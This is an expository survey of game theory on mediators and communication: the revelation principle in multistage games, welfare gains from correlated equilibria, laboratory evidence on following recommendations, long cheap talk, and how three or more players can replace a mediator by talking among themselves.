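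A canonical mediator can't produce that certainty. It can never recommend C, even by mistake, because C is strictly dominated and player 1 wouldn't obey. So if player 1 chooses C, it does so by its own mistake, after hearing "A" or "B". It then has to report its signal, and it will send whichever report makes punishment least likely, whatever the signal was. Player 1 will therefore be honest after both signals only if the mediator is just as likely to recommend punishment after a report of n as after a report of p. In that case, player 2 can put a probability of at most ½ on C and p together when it hears "punish", so it refuses to punish. Without the threat of punishment, player 1 can get ½ by choosing between A and B at random, so the scheme fails.

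Adding one message solves this problem. Let k be a large number. With probability 1/k, the mediator mistakenly sends player 1 a "free pass" in period 1, which is a promise to ignore what player 1 reports later. A player with a free pass chooses C by mistake with probability 1/k, and then has no reason to lie about its signal. If it reports C and p, the mediator breaks its promise with probability 1/k and recommends punishment. A player who receives ordinary advice makes each possible mistake with probability only 1/k⁴.

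Suppose player 2 sees a mismatch and hears "punish". Either player 1 disobeyed ordinary advice, which has a probability of about 2/k⁴, or a free pass, a mistaken C, a signal of p and a broken promise all occurred, which has a probability of 1/(2k³). For k = 1,000, the odds favor the free pass by about 250 to 1. As k grows, player 2's belief in the free pass approaches certainty, so player 2 is willing to punish. The probability that the mediator sends a free pass shrinks to zero, so in equilibrium player 1 never receives one.

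Sequential equilibrium permits this, but player 2 must then prefer an explanation with three mistakes to one with a single mistake. A designer would have little reason to expect real players to settle on exactly those beliefs.

In this game the mediator could use the word "C" as the free pass, since it has no other use for that word. Sugaya and Wolitzky extend the example so that no spare word is available, and then a mediator limited to naming actions achieves less. They also prove that some communication system can produce a given outcome in sequential equilibrium if and only if the outcome comes from a canonical Nash equilibrium without codominated actions. One extra message to each player in each period is always enough to produce these outcomes. Myerson's method therefore still finds the right set of outcomes, though a mediator may need the extra message to produce them.

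### Games in which it survives

The counterexample needs a mediator that relies on an honest report from a player who has already made a mistake. In several common classes of games that need doesn't arise, and Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the revelation principle holds for sequential equilibrium in all of them:

- games with a single player;
- games of pure adverse selection, in which players report and the mediator decides everything;
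- games of pure moral hazard, in which payoffs add up period by period and the players' signals don't affect them, such as finitely repeated games without private information;
- social learning games, in which each player acts once and cares only about its own action and the state of the world.

It also holds for any equilibrium in which no player could ever be sure that another had deviated.

A small change to a model can remove the guarantee that the revelation principle holds. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2019), in an earlier version of the paper, discuss a model by Kremer, Mansour and Perry in which a planner wants commuters to try out different routes. The principle holds there because one commuter's choice doesn't affect another's journey. It would not be guaranteed to hold if the commuters chose routes repeatedly and got in each other's way.

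The principle holds for all finite multistage games under a weaker solution concept, which Sugaya and Wolitzky call conditional probability perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Every player must act rationally after every history, and all beliefs must come from one shared conditional probability system, but mistakes need not be independent. In the counterexample, player 2 may then believe that the mediator tends to recommend punishment by mistake exactly when player 1 has chosen C and seen p, even though the mediator cannot know this. The free pass produces the same correlation legitimately, through a report.

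Both concepts let players explain surprises as mistakes by the mediator. Gerardi and Myerson show that in one-shot games with private information and three or more players, ruling out these mistakes doesn't change the set of possible outcomes. Each player reports a number along with its type, and the mediator uses the second-highest number to decide which of the original mediator's mistakes to imitate. No player can trigger a mistake alone, but a player who gets unexpected advice can believe that two others reported unusual numbers and were honest about their types. With two players, a surprised player has to conclude that the other lied about its type, so the set of outcomes may shrink. *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* (Huang, Kline and Man, 2025) uses mediator mistakes in one-shot games without private information, to refine correlated equilibrium so that players never use weakly dominated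 strategies.

### A mediator that sees everything

All the mediators so far depend on what players tell them. Makris and Renou (2023), in *Information design in multistage games*, drop this restriction to describe every outcome that extra information could produce. They start from a base game with fixed rules and consider all its expansions, which are versions in which players receive additional signals. These signals may depend on past and current states and signals and on past actions. The order of moves stays fixed, so no signal can reveal a move that comes later.

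Makris and Renou's theorem extends Bayes correlated equilibrium to several stages. Each Nash equilibrium of each expansion of the base game produces a distribution over states, original signals and actions. The set of these distributions is exactly the set that an all-knowing mediator can produce by recommending actions at every history of the base game, provided that players who have obeyed so far want to go on obeying. They prove this by adding a dummy player who sees everything and reports it to an ordinary mediator, and then applying the revelation principle. The same argument works for any solution concept that has a revelation principle, including two versions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

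Their two-stage example shows why the words "at every history" matter. Player 1 chooses T or B, and then player 2 chooses L or R without seeing player 1's choice. T and L give both players 2. B and L give player 1 a payoff of 3 and player 2 nothing. R guarantees player 2 a payoff of 1, and player 1 then gets 1 from B and less from T. Since B is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, the players end up with B and R and get 1 each. If player 2 could see player 1's choice, the players could reach T and L and get 2 each.

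Player 1 can do better still. The mediator recommends T or B with equal probability, and then recommends L if player 1 obeyed and R if it didn't. When player 2 hears "L", it thinks T and B are equally likely and expects 1 from either action, so it obeys. Player 1 gets 3 when told to play B. When told to play T, it gets 2, and switching to B would lead player 2 to play R, leaving player 1 with only 1. Player 1 therefore averages 5/2, the most it can get with any information, since player 2 can always secure 1 by choosing R. The threat of R is credible because R is player 2's best action whenever it thinks B is at least as likely as T. In practice, player 2 would need a signal that shows whether player 1 followed a private coin toss without revealing the result of the toss.

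If player 2 moves first and the payoffs stay the same, the only possible outcome is 1 each, because no signal can then reveal what player 1 has done. Even with the original order of moves, a mediator that has to ask player 1 what it did cannot improve on this, because player 1 could choose B, send the report it planned to send after T, and earn more. The all-knowing mediator therefore sets an upper limit on what a real mediator can achieve, and in this game a real mediator can get player 1 more than 1 only if it can observe player 1's move.

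## How much welfare a mediator can add

A mediator can be hard to set up and replace, so it matters how much welfare it adds. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2008), in *On the Value of Correlation*, propose two ratios for one-shot games with no private information and no negative payoffs. The mediation value is the highest total payoff in correlated equilibrium divided by the highest in Nash equilibrium. It measures how much a mediator's advice can improve on the best outcome the players could sustain alone. The enforcement value is the highest total payoff of any outcome in the game divided by the highest in correlated equilibrium. It measures how much more a mediator could add if it could compel the players instead of advising them.

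In Chicken, the best device gives the drivers a total of 10.5 and the best Nash equilibrium gives them 28/3, so the mediation value is 9/8, a gain of 12.5% from advice alone. If the mediator could force both drivers to swerve, the total would be 12, so the enforcement value is 12/10.5, or 8/7, a further gain of about 14%.

Both ratios change if a constant is added to every payoff. Adding 10 to every payoff in Chicken, for example, lowers the mediation value from 1.125 to 1.04 without changing anyone's incentives. Using the best Nash equilibrium as the benchmark is also a choice, which Ashlagi and colleagues call a matter of taste. Players without a mediator may end up in a worse equilibrium, and a mediator that only steers them to the best one could be worth a lot to them. The mediation value doesn't count that benefit.

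### Two players with two actions

Ashlagi and colleagues prove that the mediation value of a game with two players and two actions each is never more than 4/3, and that some games come arbitrarily close to this bound. The reason is easiest to see in symmetric versions of Chicken where a crash gives both drivers a payoff of zero. In the mixed equilibrium of the original game, both drivers swerve with probability 4/9, each one-sided outcome has probability 2/9, and the drivers crash with probability 1/9. Removing the crash and scaling up the other probabilities gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which is the best device. Since the crash added nothing to the total payoff, the total rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 1/9) = 9/8.

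Let T be the payoff from going straight while the other driver swerves, and q the probability of swerving in the mixed equilibrium. Going straight yields qT on average, so the two drivers' expected total is 2qT. They crash with probability (1 − q)². Removing the crash and rescaling the other probabilities to sum to 1 raises the total to 2qT/(1 − (1 − q)²) = 2T/(2 − q).

- If q is at least 1/2, the drivers crash at most a quarter of the time, so the device beats the mixed equilibrium by a factor of at most 4/3.
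- If q is less than 1/2, a one-sided equilibrium is the better comparison. It pays the pair at least T, so the device beats it by a factor of at most 2/(2 − q), which is again below 4/3.

The mediation value comes close to the limit if each player gets 99 when both swerve and 0 when they crash, and if, when only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 100. Then q is 1/2. The best Nash equilibrium gives the pair a total of 101, while three equally likely cards give them an expected total of 133.3, so the mediation value is 1.32.

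The enforcement value has no such limit, even in games this small. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection pays 1 each, mutual cooperation pays x each, and a lone defector gets x + 1 while the other player gets nothing. The players will follow only advice to defect, so the enforcement value is x, which can be arbitrarily large.

### A third action or a third player

The limit on the mediation value disappears as soon as one of the two players has a third action or a third player joins, even if every payoff lies between 0 and 1. Ashlagi and colleagues give a three-player game in which every Nash equilibrium pays everybody nothing. Player 1 chooses the row, player 2 chooses left or right, and player 3 chooses west or east:

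| | Left, west | Right, west | Left, east | Right, east |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 5, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 0 |

A mediator can toss a coin to decide whether to tell players 2 and 3 to play "right, west" or "left, east", without telling player 1 which. It tosses a second coin to choose player 1's row. All three are willing to obey, and their total payoff averages 4.25.

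Players who randomize independently can't copy this. Player 2's choice affects its own payoff only when player 3 plays east, and in that case player 2 will mix only if player 1 plays top with probability 3/7. Player 3's choice affects its own payoff only when player 2 plays right, and in that case player 3 will mix only if that probability is 1/2. Player 1 can't meet both conditions. The shared coin removes this conflict because when player 2 hears "right", it knows that player 3 is playing west and that its own choice doesn't affect its payoff.

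The mediation value of this game is infinite, but the gain is fragile because player 1 is always indifferent between obeying and disobeying, and each of the others is indifferent after at least one of its two recommendations. Two-player games can't have an infinite mediation value, since their best Nash total is zero only if every payoff is zero. Their mediation value can still be arbitrarily large when the game contains a very large prize that the players almost never reach by randomizing independently.

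### Crowds

In a congestion game, each player picks a facility, such as a road, and its payoff depends on how many players pick the same one. Suppose a single driver on a fast road gets 24, two get 12 each and three get nothing, while every driver on a slow road gets 8. Without a mediator, three drivers can get a total of at most 32, with two on the fast road and one on the slow road. One driver on the fast road and two on the slow road would get a total of 40, but then either driver on the slow road would switch to get 12.

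A mediator can choose at random among the six ways of dividing the drivers that leave neither road empty. A driver who hears "slow" gets 8 by obeying. Switching would give the driver 12 with probability 2/3 and nothing otherwise, which also averages 8. The drivers' total payoff averages 36, so the mediation value is at least 9/8.

Ashlagi and colleagues prove that with two facilities whose payoffs fall linearly with the number of users, the mediation value is at most the golden ratio, about 1.62, for any number of players. They know of no such game with a value above 9/8. If payoffs can fall in any pattern, the value is unbounded even with three players and two facilities. With two players and falling payoffs, a mediator's advice adds no welfare.

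A mediator can do more when players dislike too little company as well as too much. The El Farol game is named after a bar in Santa Fe that is unpleasant when crowded. In *The Power of Mediation in an Extended El Farol Game*, Mitsche, Saad and Saia (2013) study a version in which an empty bar is unpleasant too. The players minimize costs, so the ratios are inverted to stay above 1. Staying home costs 1. Suppose the cost of going is 2.01 if the bar is empty, falls steadily to 0 when 99% of a large population goes, and then rises to 1 if everybody goes.

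In the best Nash equilibrium, everybody bears a cost of 1. The best mediator tells everybody to stay home on about 1% of nights and tells a random 99% of people to go on the other nights. Anyone told to go can be sure of a pleasant evening. Anyone told to stay is either among the 1% left out or it is a night when nobody goes, and the two cases are almost equally likely. Going would therefore cost them 1 on average, the same as staying home. The mediator lowers the average cost to about 0.02, for a mediation value of about 51. As the ideal crowd approaches the whole population, the mediation value grows without limit.

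How well the scheme works depends on how unpleasant it is to turn up alone. If the cost of turning up alone is only 1.01, the mediator has to keep everybody at home on about half of all nights so that people told to stay home will do so. The average cost is then about 0.5, while a mediator who could compel people could reduce it to 0.01. The mediation value is therefore only about 2, and the enforcement value is about 50. Mitsche and colleagues show that the enforcement value can also grow without limit.

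### Counting the players who randomize

In *Extreme Equilibria*, Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv (2026) give a test for whether a Nash equilibrium is a corner of the set of correlated equilibria. The test requires almost no details of the game, because a regular Nash equilibrium is a corner if and only if at most two players randomize. Regular equilibria are those that survive small changes in the payoffs, and in almost every game all the equilibria are regular. A Nash equilibrium that isn't a corner is an average of two other correlated equilibria. For any goal that is linear in the probabilities, such as total payoff, at least one of those two does better than the Nash equilibrium, unless the goal ranks them equally.

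When each player has two actions, a counting argument is enough. With n players there are at most 2n obedience constraints, so a corner of the set they define gives positive probability to at most 2n + 1 combinations of actions. If all n players randomize, all 2ⁿ combinations have positive probability. With three players that is eight combinations, one more than the maximum for a corner, so the resulting distribution is not a corner. The general proof is harder because players may randomize over different numbers of actions.

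In almost every game, some correlated equilibrium gives a higher total payoff than any Nash equilibrium in which three or more players randomize. If at least 8 + log₂ n of the n players randomize, some correlated equilibrium makes every player better off. In a game with 1,000 players, 18 are enough.

The test has two limits. First, a corner need not be the best point for a particular goal. The mixed equilibrium of Chicken is a corner, but a mediator can easily achieve a higher total payoff. Second, the improvement may be just another Nash equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't show that the mediation value exceeds 1. In some games a mediator can't improve anything because there is only one correlated equilibrium. Rudov and colleagues note that this is true of several standard models of competing firms, including Cournot oligopoly, in which firms choose quantities.

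They also construct games in which a mediator achieves a higher average payoff than any Nash equilibrium. In one, each member of a large population chooses whether to act. Staying out yields 0, and acting yields 8θ(1 − θ) − 1 when a fraction θ of the population acts. As the population grows, everyone's payoff in every Nash equilibrium approaches 0. With probability 0.77, the mediator tells about 65% of people to act and the rest to stay out. Otherwise it tells everybody to stay out. This achieves an average payoff of 0.41, which could rise to 0.55 if people could be compelled to follow instructions. As in the El Farol game, those told to stay out obey because they might otherwise be acting alone.

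### Mediators that do harm

A mediator might be incompetent or have interests of its own, and obedience can be an equilibrium even when its advice is bad. *The Price of Mediation* (Bradonjić, Ercal and colleagues, 2014) compares the worst correlated equilibrium with the worst Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, a mediator can tell both drivers to go straight with probability 1/5, and tell only the first or only the second to go straight, and the other to swerve, with probability 2/5 each. A driver told to go straight has an expected payoff of 14/3 from either action, and one told to swerve knows that the other will go straight, so neither gains by disobeying. Their expected total payoff is 7.2, compared with 9 in the worst Nash equilibrium.

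Bradonjić and colleagues show that in two-player, two-action games, a mediator can cut the worst total payoff by up to a third or, in games where players minimize costs, almost double the worst total cost. With three actions each, the harm has no limit. In congestion games with identical facilities, the mediator cannot do extra harm if costs rise linearly with the number of users, but the harm can grow exponentially with the number of players if costs rise ever more steeply. All these results assume that players keep obeying the mediator because they expect the others to obey.

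### What people do with the advice

Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, tested this assumption with a form of Chicken. Players earned 39 each if both swerved and 3 each if they crashed. If only one swerved, that player earned 9 and the other earned 48. The device recommended that both swerve a quarter of the time, and it never recommended a crash. If all subjects had followed its recommendations, they would have earned 31.1 each on average, compared with 20.4 in the mixed equilibrium. They followed about 80% of the recommendations, and their earnings fell between the two figures.

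That design can't show whether subjects trusted the device or generally liked advice that promised more money. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, therefore compared four devices, including a harmful one and one whose advice was not an equilibrium. Their 192 subjects played Chicken against changing opponents for 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without. Players earned 7 each if both swerved and nothing if they crashed. If only one swerved, that player earned 3 and the other earned 9. The table also gives the follow rate expected if subjects ignored the advice and played the mixed equilibrium.

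| Device | Payoff if all obey | Advice followed | Expected if ignored | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Good:** three equally likely cards, no crash | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 5.44 |
| **Coin:** one-sided outcomes only | 6.00 | 67% | 50% | 5.65 |
| **Bad:** crash with probability 1/5 | 4.80 | 54% | 48% | 5.18 |
| **Too good:** mutual swerving with probability 4/5, not an equilibrium | 6.80 | 60% | 58% | 5.35 |
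| **None** | – | – | – | 5.39 |

Subjects largely ignored the advice that was not an equilibrium, so they weren't just trying to please the experimenter. They also had little trust in the bad device, which suggests that the worst cases in *The Price of Mediation* overstate the danger from a mediator whose odds are public. But the good device barely raised earnings above what subjects got with no advice. In theory it beats a fair coin by a third of a point per player, but disobedience reduced earnings by almost nine-tenths of a point. Subjects earned more with the coin, although the differences in earnings between the four devices were not statistically significant.

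Cason and Sharma studied why subjects disobey recommendations by pairing them with robots that always obeyed. Subjects then followed their own recommendations too, even when another person received the robot's earnings. They had therefore disobeyed because they doubted that other people would obey, rather than because they cared how much the other player earned.

The mediator's motives also matter. Kuang, Weber and Dana (2006) had an adviser recommend actions in games where the players' only problem was to coordinate. The same advice was less effective when players knew that the adviser would earn money if they followed it.

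## Two players who can only talk

Two players without a mediator can toss a fair coin together, even if neither trusts the other. Each announces 0 or 1 at the same moment. An even sum counts as heads and an odd sum as tails. If row picks its number with a private fair coin, the sum is equally likely to be even or odd whatever column announces, so one honest player is enough to make the result fair. This is called a jointly controlled lottery. Forges traces it to a 1968 report that Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns wrote for the US disarmament agency.

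The players have to announce their numbers simultaneously. Suppose the drivers in Chicken agree that row goes straight on heads and column goes straight on tails. If row announces first, column can then pick a number that makes the sum odd, which counts as tails, and get a payoff of 7 every time.

The same method produces any rational probability. To make an event happen with probability 2/3, each player announces 0, 1 or 2, and the event happens if the sum leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3. If even one player picks uniformly, all three remainders are equally likely. With numbers from 0 to n − 1, the players can produce any probability m/n. If one of them stays silent, the other can count the silence as a 0.

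### Both players hear everything

In Chicken, the lottery can replace the public coin and give each driver an expected payoff of 4.5. Neither the lottery nor any other conversation can replace the card dealer. Each message depends only on what its sender has already heard and on the sender's private coin tosses. The two players' tosses start out independent, and they remain independent given the whole conversation, because each message carries information about only one player's tosses. When the talking ends, the drivers therefore choose their moves independently, and each must be choosing a best reply to the other. Their choices form a Nash equilibrium, so the conversation can only select among Nash equilibria at random.

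In Chicken, the drivers therefore can't both average more than 14/3, however long they talk, so they can't match the averages of 5 and 21/4 each that are possible with a mediator. The argument assumes that players can work out everything a message implies. Cryptographic protocols avoid this assumption by relying on limits to computing power.

### When one message is not enough

Talk can do more when one player, the sender, has private information and the other, the receiver, has to act. In the equilibrium Forges gives for the job game, a creative worker sends message R with probability 3/4 and L otherwise, while an administrative worker does the reverse. The employer answers R with the exotic creative post with probability 7/12 and the local creative post otherwise. It answers L with the local administrative post with probability 5/8 and the exotic one otherwise. Either message then gives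 each type of worker the same payoff as the noisy mediator did.

Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, showed that long conversations can achieve more than a single message, even when only one player has private information. A small example shows how. A mechanic knows whether a car has an engine fault, a gearbox fault or no fault, each equally likely. The owner knows only the odds. The mechanic's payoff comes first:

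| | Repair engine | Repair gearbox | Other garage | Drive home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Engine fault** | 6, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **Gearbox fault** | 0, 0 | 6, 3 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **No fault** | 6, −3 | 6, −3 | 0, 0 | 4, 3 |

An owner who learns nothing goes to another garage, which gives the mechanic 0 and the owner 4/3 on average. They can do better with this conversation:

1. The mechanic says "sound" or "faulty". After "sound", the owner drives home.
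2. After "faulty", they toss a coin by jointly controlled lottery. On tails, the talk ends and the owner goes to another garage.
3. On heads, the mechanic names the fault, and the owner pays for that repair.

A mechanic with a faulty car expects 3 from admitting the fault and 2 from saying "sound". With a sound car, the mechanic gets 4 by telling the truth and either 6 or 0 by claiming a fault, which averages 3. An owner who knows the car has a fault but not which one gets 2 by going to another garage and only 1.5 on average by guessing at a repair. So neither player gains by deviating, and the owner averages 8/3.

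If the mechanic sends only one message, the owner can't average more than 7/3. Suppose there is a message after which the owner always drives home. The owner would do this only if the car might be sound, so a mechanic with a sound car sometimes sends this message and gets 4. No other message can then give that mechanic more than 4, so none can lead to a certain repair or to a mixture of repairing and driving home. An owner who ever pays for a repair must therefore be indifferent between repairing and going to another garage, and would do just as well by never repairing. Never repairing gives the owner at most 2 with a fault and 3 without, or 7/3 on average. If there is no message after which the owner always drives home, the owner would do just as well by never driving home, which gives at most 2 on average.

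The lottery mixes two conversations that would each fail on their own. If the mechanic always named the fault, a mechanic with a sound car would claim a fault to get 6. If the talk always stopped at "faulty", a mechanic with a faulty car would say "sound" to get 2 instead of 0. Raising the probability of heads to 2/3 gives the mechanic 4 whatever the state of the car, and the owner 25/9. With a single message, the mechanic can't get more than 4 from any car.

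The coin has to be joint because after "faulty" both sides would rather go on to step 3. This preference also makes the scheme fragile, since both would gain by talking anyway when the coin comes up tails. A mechanic who expects that to happen will no longer be honest about sound cars.

### Disclosures and lotteries

Aumann and Hart's characterization of long talk tracks the receiver's belief and the expected payoff of each type of sender. These can change only when the sender discloses something or the players hold a lottery. A disclosure changes the belief but not the sender's payoffs, because a sender who might send either of two messages must be indifferent between them. If a type never sends a certain message, Aumann and Hart assign it a fictitious payoff there to preserve the equality. A lottery changes the payoffs but not the belief, because nobody uses private information. At every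 step, the average of the possible new values equals the old value.

A random path that follows these rules is a dimartingale. An outcome is an equilibrium outcome of long talk exactly when a dimartingale leads from it to outcomes that need no further disclosure. A set of outcomes is diconvex if it contains every average of two of its points that share either the belief or the sender's payoffs. Conversations with a fixed number of rounds can reach the outcomes possible without disclosure, plus any that can be built from them by repeatedly adding such averages.

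Talk without a deadline can reach more. Aumann and Hart's "four frogs" example shows why. In a simplified version with a single payoff number, suppose that talk can end at only four points:

- belief 0.2 and payoff 3;
- belief 0.6 and payoff 4;
- belief 0.8 and payoff 2;
- belief 0.4 and payoff 1.

No two of these points share a belief or a payoff. A conversation with a deadline therefore can't lead to them, because its last step would have to lead to two points that share one or the other. Without a deadline, the players can start at belief 0.4 and payoff 3. A disclosure takes them to belief 0.2, where they stop, or to belief 0.6. From belief 0.6, a lottery takes them to payoff 4, where they stop, or to payoff 2. From payoff 2, a disclosure takes them to belief 0.8, where they stop, or back to belief 0.4. A lottery then takes them to payoff 1, where they stop, or back to the starting point.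 Each step ends the talk with probability 1/2, so the chance that they are still talking after ten steps is 1 in 1,024, but no number of steps is certain to end it.

In a real game, the receiver can act without disclosure, whatever its belief, and each type has its own payoff. Forges nevertheless constructed a game that produces the same cycle, and in 1990 recast it as a story about an employer and a job candidate. Both types of candidate do much better when talk is unlimited than when it has any fixed deadline.

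Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017), in *Straight Talk*, found that length also matters in the standard economic model of advice. The sender sees a number θ, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose an action as close as possible to θ, and the sender wants it close to θ + b, where b is the sender's bias. Chen and colleagues study conversations like the mechanic's, in which one message and one result of each lottery end the talk. Together with earlier results, theirs give this picture:

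| Bias b | One message | Conversation | Mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/8 | Informative | As good as the best mediator | Informative |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | Informative | Better with every added round | Better still |
| 1/4 to 0.354 | Uninformative | Better with every added round | Better still |
| 0.354 to 1/2 | Uninformative | Uninformative | Informative |
| Above 1/2 | Uninformative | Uninformative | Uninformative |

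Other forms of conversation exist, and Chen and colleagues could rule out that they do better only for talk with two rounds of messages.

### Finding a good conversation

The characterization doesn't tell players how to find the best conversation. Chen and colleagues call it "as beautiful as it is intractable" in a setting like theirs. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* that even with a single message, finding the equilibrium that is best for the sender, or for total welfare, is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a huge class of problems for which no fast method is known. Deciding whether the receiver can gain anything by listening is also NP-hard. The best mediator, by contrast, can be found just by solving a linear program.

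Finding a nearly optimal equilibrium is also hard, but the proof for the sender covers only errors up to about 1/114,000 of the payoff range, so fast methods for rougher answers may exist. Babichenko and colleagues also give fast methods for finding the sender's best equilibrium when the receiver has two actions or the number of states is fixed.

*Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) adds binding promises of payment to games with two actions. If the receiver makes the promises, an algorithm finds the receiver's best equilibrium in time proportional to the number of states. If the sender makes them, finding the sender's best equilibrium is NP-hard unless the sender can randomize in private.

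### Signals before the talk

*The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) shows that when the receiver has two actions, a mediator can't raise the best payoff of either the sender or the receiver above what they can get by talking. Either the sender can't convey any useful information, or it is in the receiver's interest to take whichever action the sender names. The paper also gives a game with three actions in which both players get 1/2 with a mediator and less than that from any conversation.

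Correlated signals can close this gap. In an example by Andrés Salamanca, which Forges retells, an adviser knows whether the state is red, with probability 2/5, or blue. The client chooses A, B, C or D, and the adviser ranks these actions the same way in both states. The adviser's payoff comes first:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 2, 0 | 0, 3 | 3, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Blue** | 2, 5 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |

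Without talk, the client picks B and the adviser gets 0. However long they talk, the adviser can average at most 2. A mediator can raise this to 2.5, and so can a device that gives each of them a private slip before the adviser sends a single message. The client's slip always says that message L means A. Half the time, the adviser's slip says to send R whatever the state, and the client's says that R means C. Otherwise, the adviser's slip says to send R for red and L for blue, and the client's is equally likely to say that R means C or that R means D.

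An adviser told to distinguish the states expects 2 from either message, so lying gains nothing. An adviser told always to send R gets 3. A client who hears R and whose slip reads "C" thinks red and blue are equally likely, so C is a best choice. If the slip reads "D", the state must be red, and D is best. The device receives no information about the state.

Vida and Forges (*Theoretical Economics*, 2013) extended this to any finite two-player game in which both players may have private information and both act. If the players receive correlated signals that are independent of their types, direct talk can produce essentially every communication equilibrium. The signals can arrive before the players learn their types. The theorem requires only that the equilibrium give each type of each player strictly more than the payoff the other player could hold it to as punishment.

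The difficulty is that one player might learn something useful before the other. Vida and Forges give an example in which each player holds a random bit, and the right action is the sum of the bits modulo 2. If both act correctly, they get 3 each. If only one does, that player gets 6 and the other gets −2. If both are wrong, they get nothing. Each player's bit also comes with a code that the other player can use to check it. A mediator can get them 3 each by revealing nothing useful when a code is wrong. Talk with a deadline can't achieve this, even with signals, because some player must still depend on the other's last message. The player sending that message can send gibberish instead, learn the answer and leave its partner guessing.

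Vida and Forges solve this by hiding which stage matters:

1. The device secretly picks one stage of the talk as the real one. It gives each player scrambled names for its own types, encoded actions to pass to the other player, keys for decoding its own action, and codes for checking messages.
2. Each player announces the scrambled name of its type.
3. At every later stage, the players simultaneously send each other an encoded action, a label and the codes that go with them.
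4. The labels match only at the real stage, and the players find this out only after both have sent their messages. They then stop, decode their actions and play.
5. If a code is wrong, the player who notices ends the talk and punishes the other.

A player who cheats before the real stage has learned nothing useful, so the punishment still works. In the example with two bits, the punishment is to act at random, which limits the cheater's payoff to 7/4. Let z be the probability that the next stage is the real one. Ignoring lucky guesses at the codes, a player wouldn't gain by cheating as long as 6z + (7/4)(1 − z) ≤ 3, or z ≤ 5/17, even if cheating at the real stage earned the full 6. Games with a stronger temptation to cheat need a smaller z and therefore a longer conversation.

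The device still draws at random and sends each player their part privately. It also hides which stage is real, so that neither player learns that stage's result first. But it no longer collects reports, so the players don't have to reveal their types to it. They still have to trust it to keep each player's signals secret from the other, because anyone who knows how it scrambled a player's types can work out that player's type from the first announcement. In Chicken the drivers have nothing to report, so the theorem doesn't help them, and the signals they need are the mediator's cards.

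## Replacing the mediator by talk among three or more players

A third player can carry information between two others without being able to read it. Suppose two people each hold a playing card and want to find out whether the cards are the same without showing them. They agree on a secret code that renames every card, and each sends the coded name of their card to a third person, who can see whether the names match but doesn't know which cards they stand for. Bárány and Füredi (1983), in *Mental Poker with Three or More Players*, use codes like this to deal poker hands by telephone, and prove that three or more players can deal fairly, with each learning only their own hand. Two players can't do this because each hears everything the other hears.

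In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and tells each player only its own action. Imre Bárány proved in *Fair Distribution Protocols or How the Players Replace Fortune* (1992) that four or more players can make this draw themselves by talking, with each still learning only its own action.

### Two drivers and two bystanders

Suppose two bystanders, Ann and Bob, join the game of Chicken. They have no move but may care how the game ends. The players want to draw one of the three equally likely cards. A small version of Bárány's protocol works as follows.

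1. Ann assigns the numbers 1, 2 and 3 to the cards at random and privately tells Bob the result.
2. Row picks one of the numbers at random and privately tells column.
3. Ann and Bob each send row a list of row's moves, one for each number. They each send column a list of column's moves.
4. Each driver looks up the number on its own list and makes that move.

Ann's assignment might look like this:

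| Number | Card | Row's list | Column's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Only row goes straight | Straight | Swerve |
| **2** | Only column goes straight | Swerve | Straight |
| **3** | Both swerve | Swerve | Swerve |

If row picked 2, row swerves and column goes straight. Row's list shows that 2 isn't the card on which row goes straight, but the other two cards remain equally likely, as they would after a mediator's advice. Only the bystanders know the cards, and only the drivers know the number. The draw is fair as long as either Ann or row chooses at random. Row has to pick the number before the lists arrive, because otherwise it would pick 1.

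Suppose Ann would enjoy a crash. She could send row a list with "straight" next to 2. Bob's list has "straight" next to 1, so row knows that one of them is lying, but not which. In Bárány's scheme, as Gerardi (2000) explains in *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information*, the player who received the conflicting messages then stops the talk and reports the conflict. The players check the record of past messages in public, identify the liar and hold that player to the lowest payoff they can force. A player who raises a false alarm gets the same punishment.

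Bárány's result needs four players because, with only two senders and a receiver, every message would be common knowledge. The players also need private channels and some way to verify old messages.

The probabilities have to be rational, because the players draw from a finite deck of equally likely cards. The best device for Chicken, for example, uses four cards, two of which stand for both drivers swerving. This restriction matters little in practice because, as Gerardi notes, if a game's payoffs are rational, every correlated equilibrium is an average of correlated equilibria with rational probabilities. Two players can choose among those with a jointly controlled lottery, in which they each announce a number between 0 and 1 and keep the fractional part of the sum.

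### When the bystanders have to act

The small version is simple because Ann and Bob have nothing to learn. Suppose Bob has a move too, and that it depends on the card. He knows which card each number stands for, so he mustn't learn the number. The full protocol, which Laclau and colleagues set out in their own notation, solves this with more codes:

1. Row and column send Bob a code word in place of the number.
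2. Ann and row agree on secret names for the cards. Column receives, in pieces, a list that gives the secret name for each number, but it never learns which cards the names stand for.
3. Ann and column can now both send Bob a list that turns each code word into a secret name.
4. Ann and row both tell Bob which move goes with each secret name.

Bob looks up the code word, finds the secret name and then finds his move. The secret names are needed because two players have to send Bob the list in step 3, and Ann is the only other player who knows the original assignment. With the names, column can confirm Ann's list without being able to read the card.

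### Adding private information

In 1990, Forges extended Bárány's result to games with private information. Gerardi describes the construction in two parts. Forges first showed that with four or more players, a correlation device that receives no reports can replace a mediator that receives them, if the players talk after hearing the device's signals. The players can then produce those signals themselves with Bárány's protocol.

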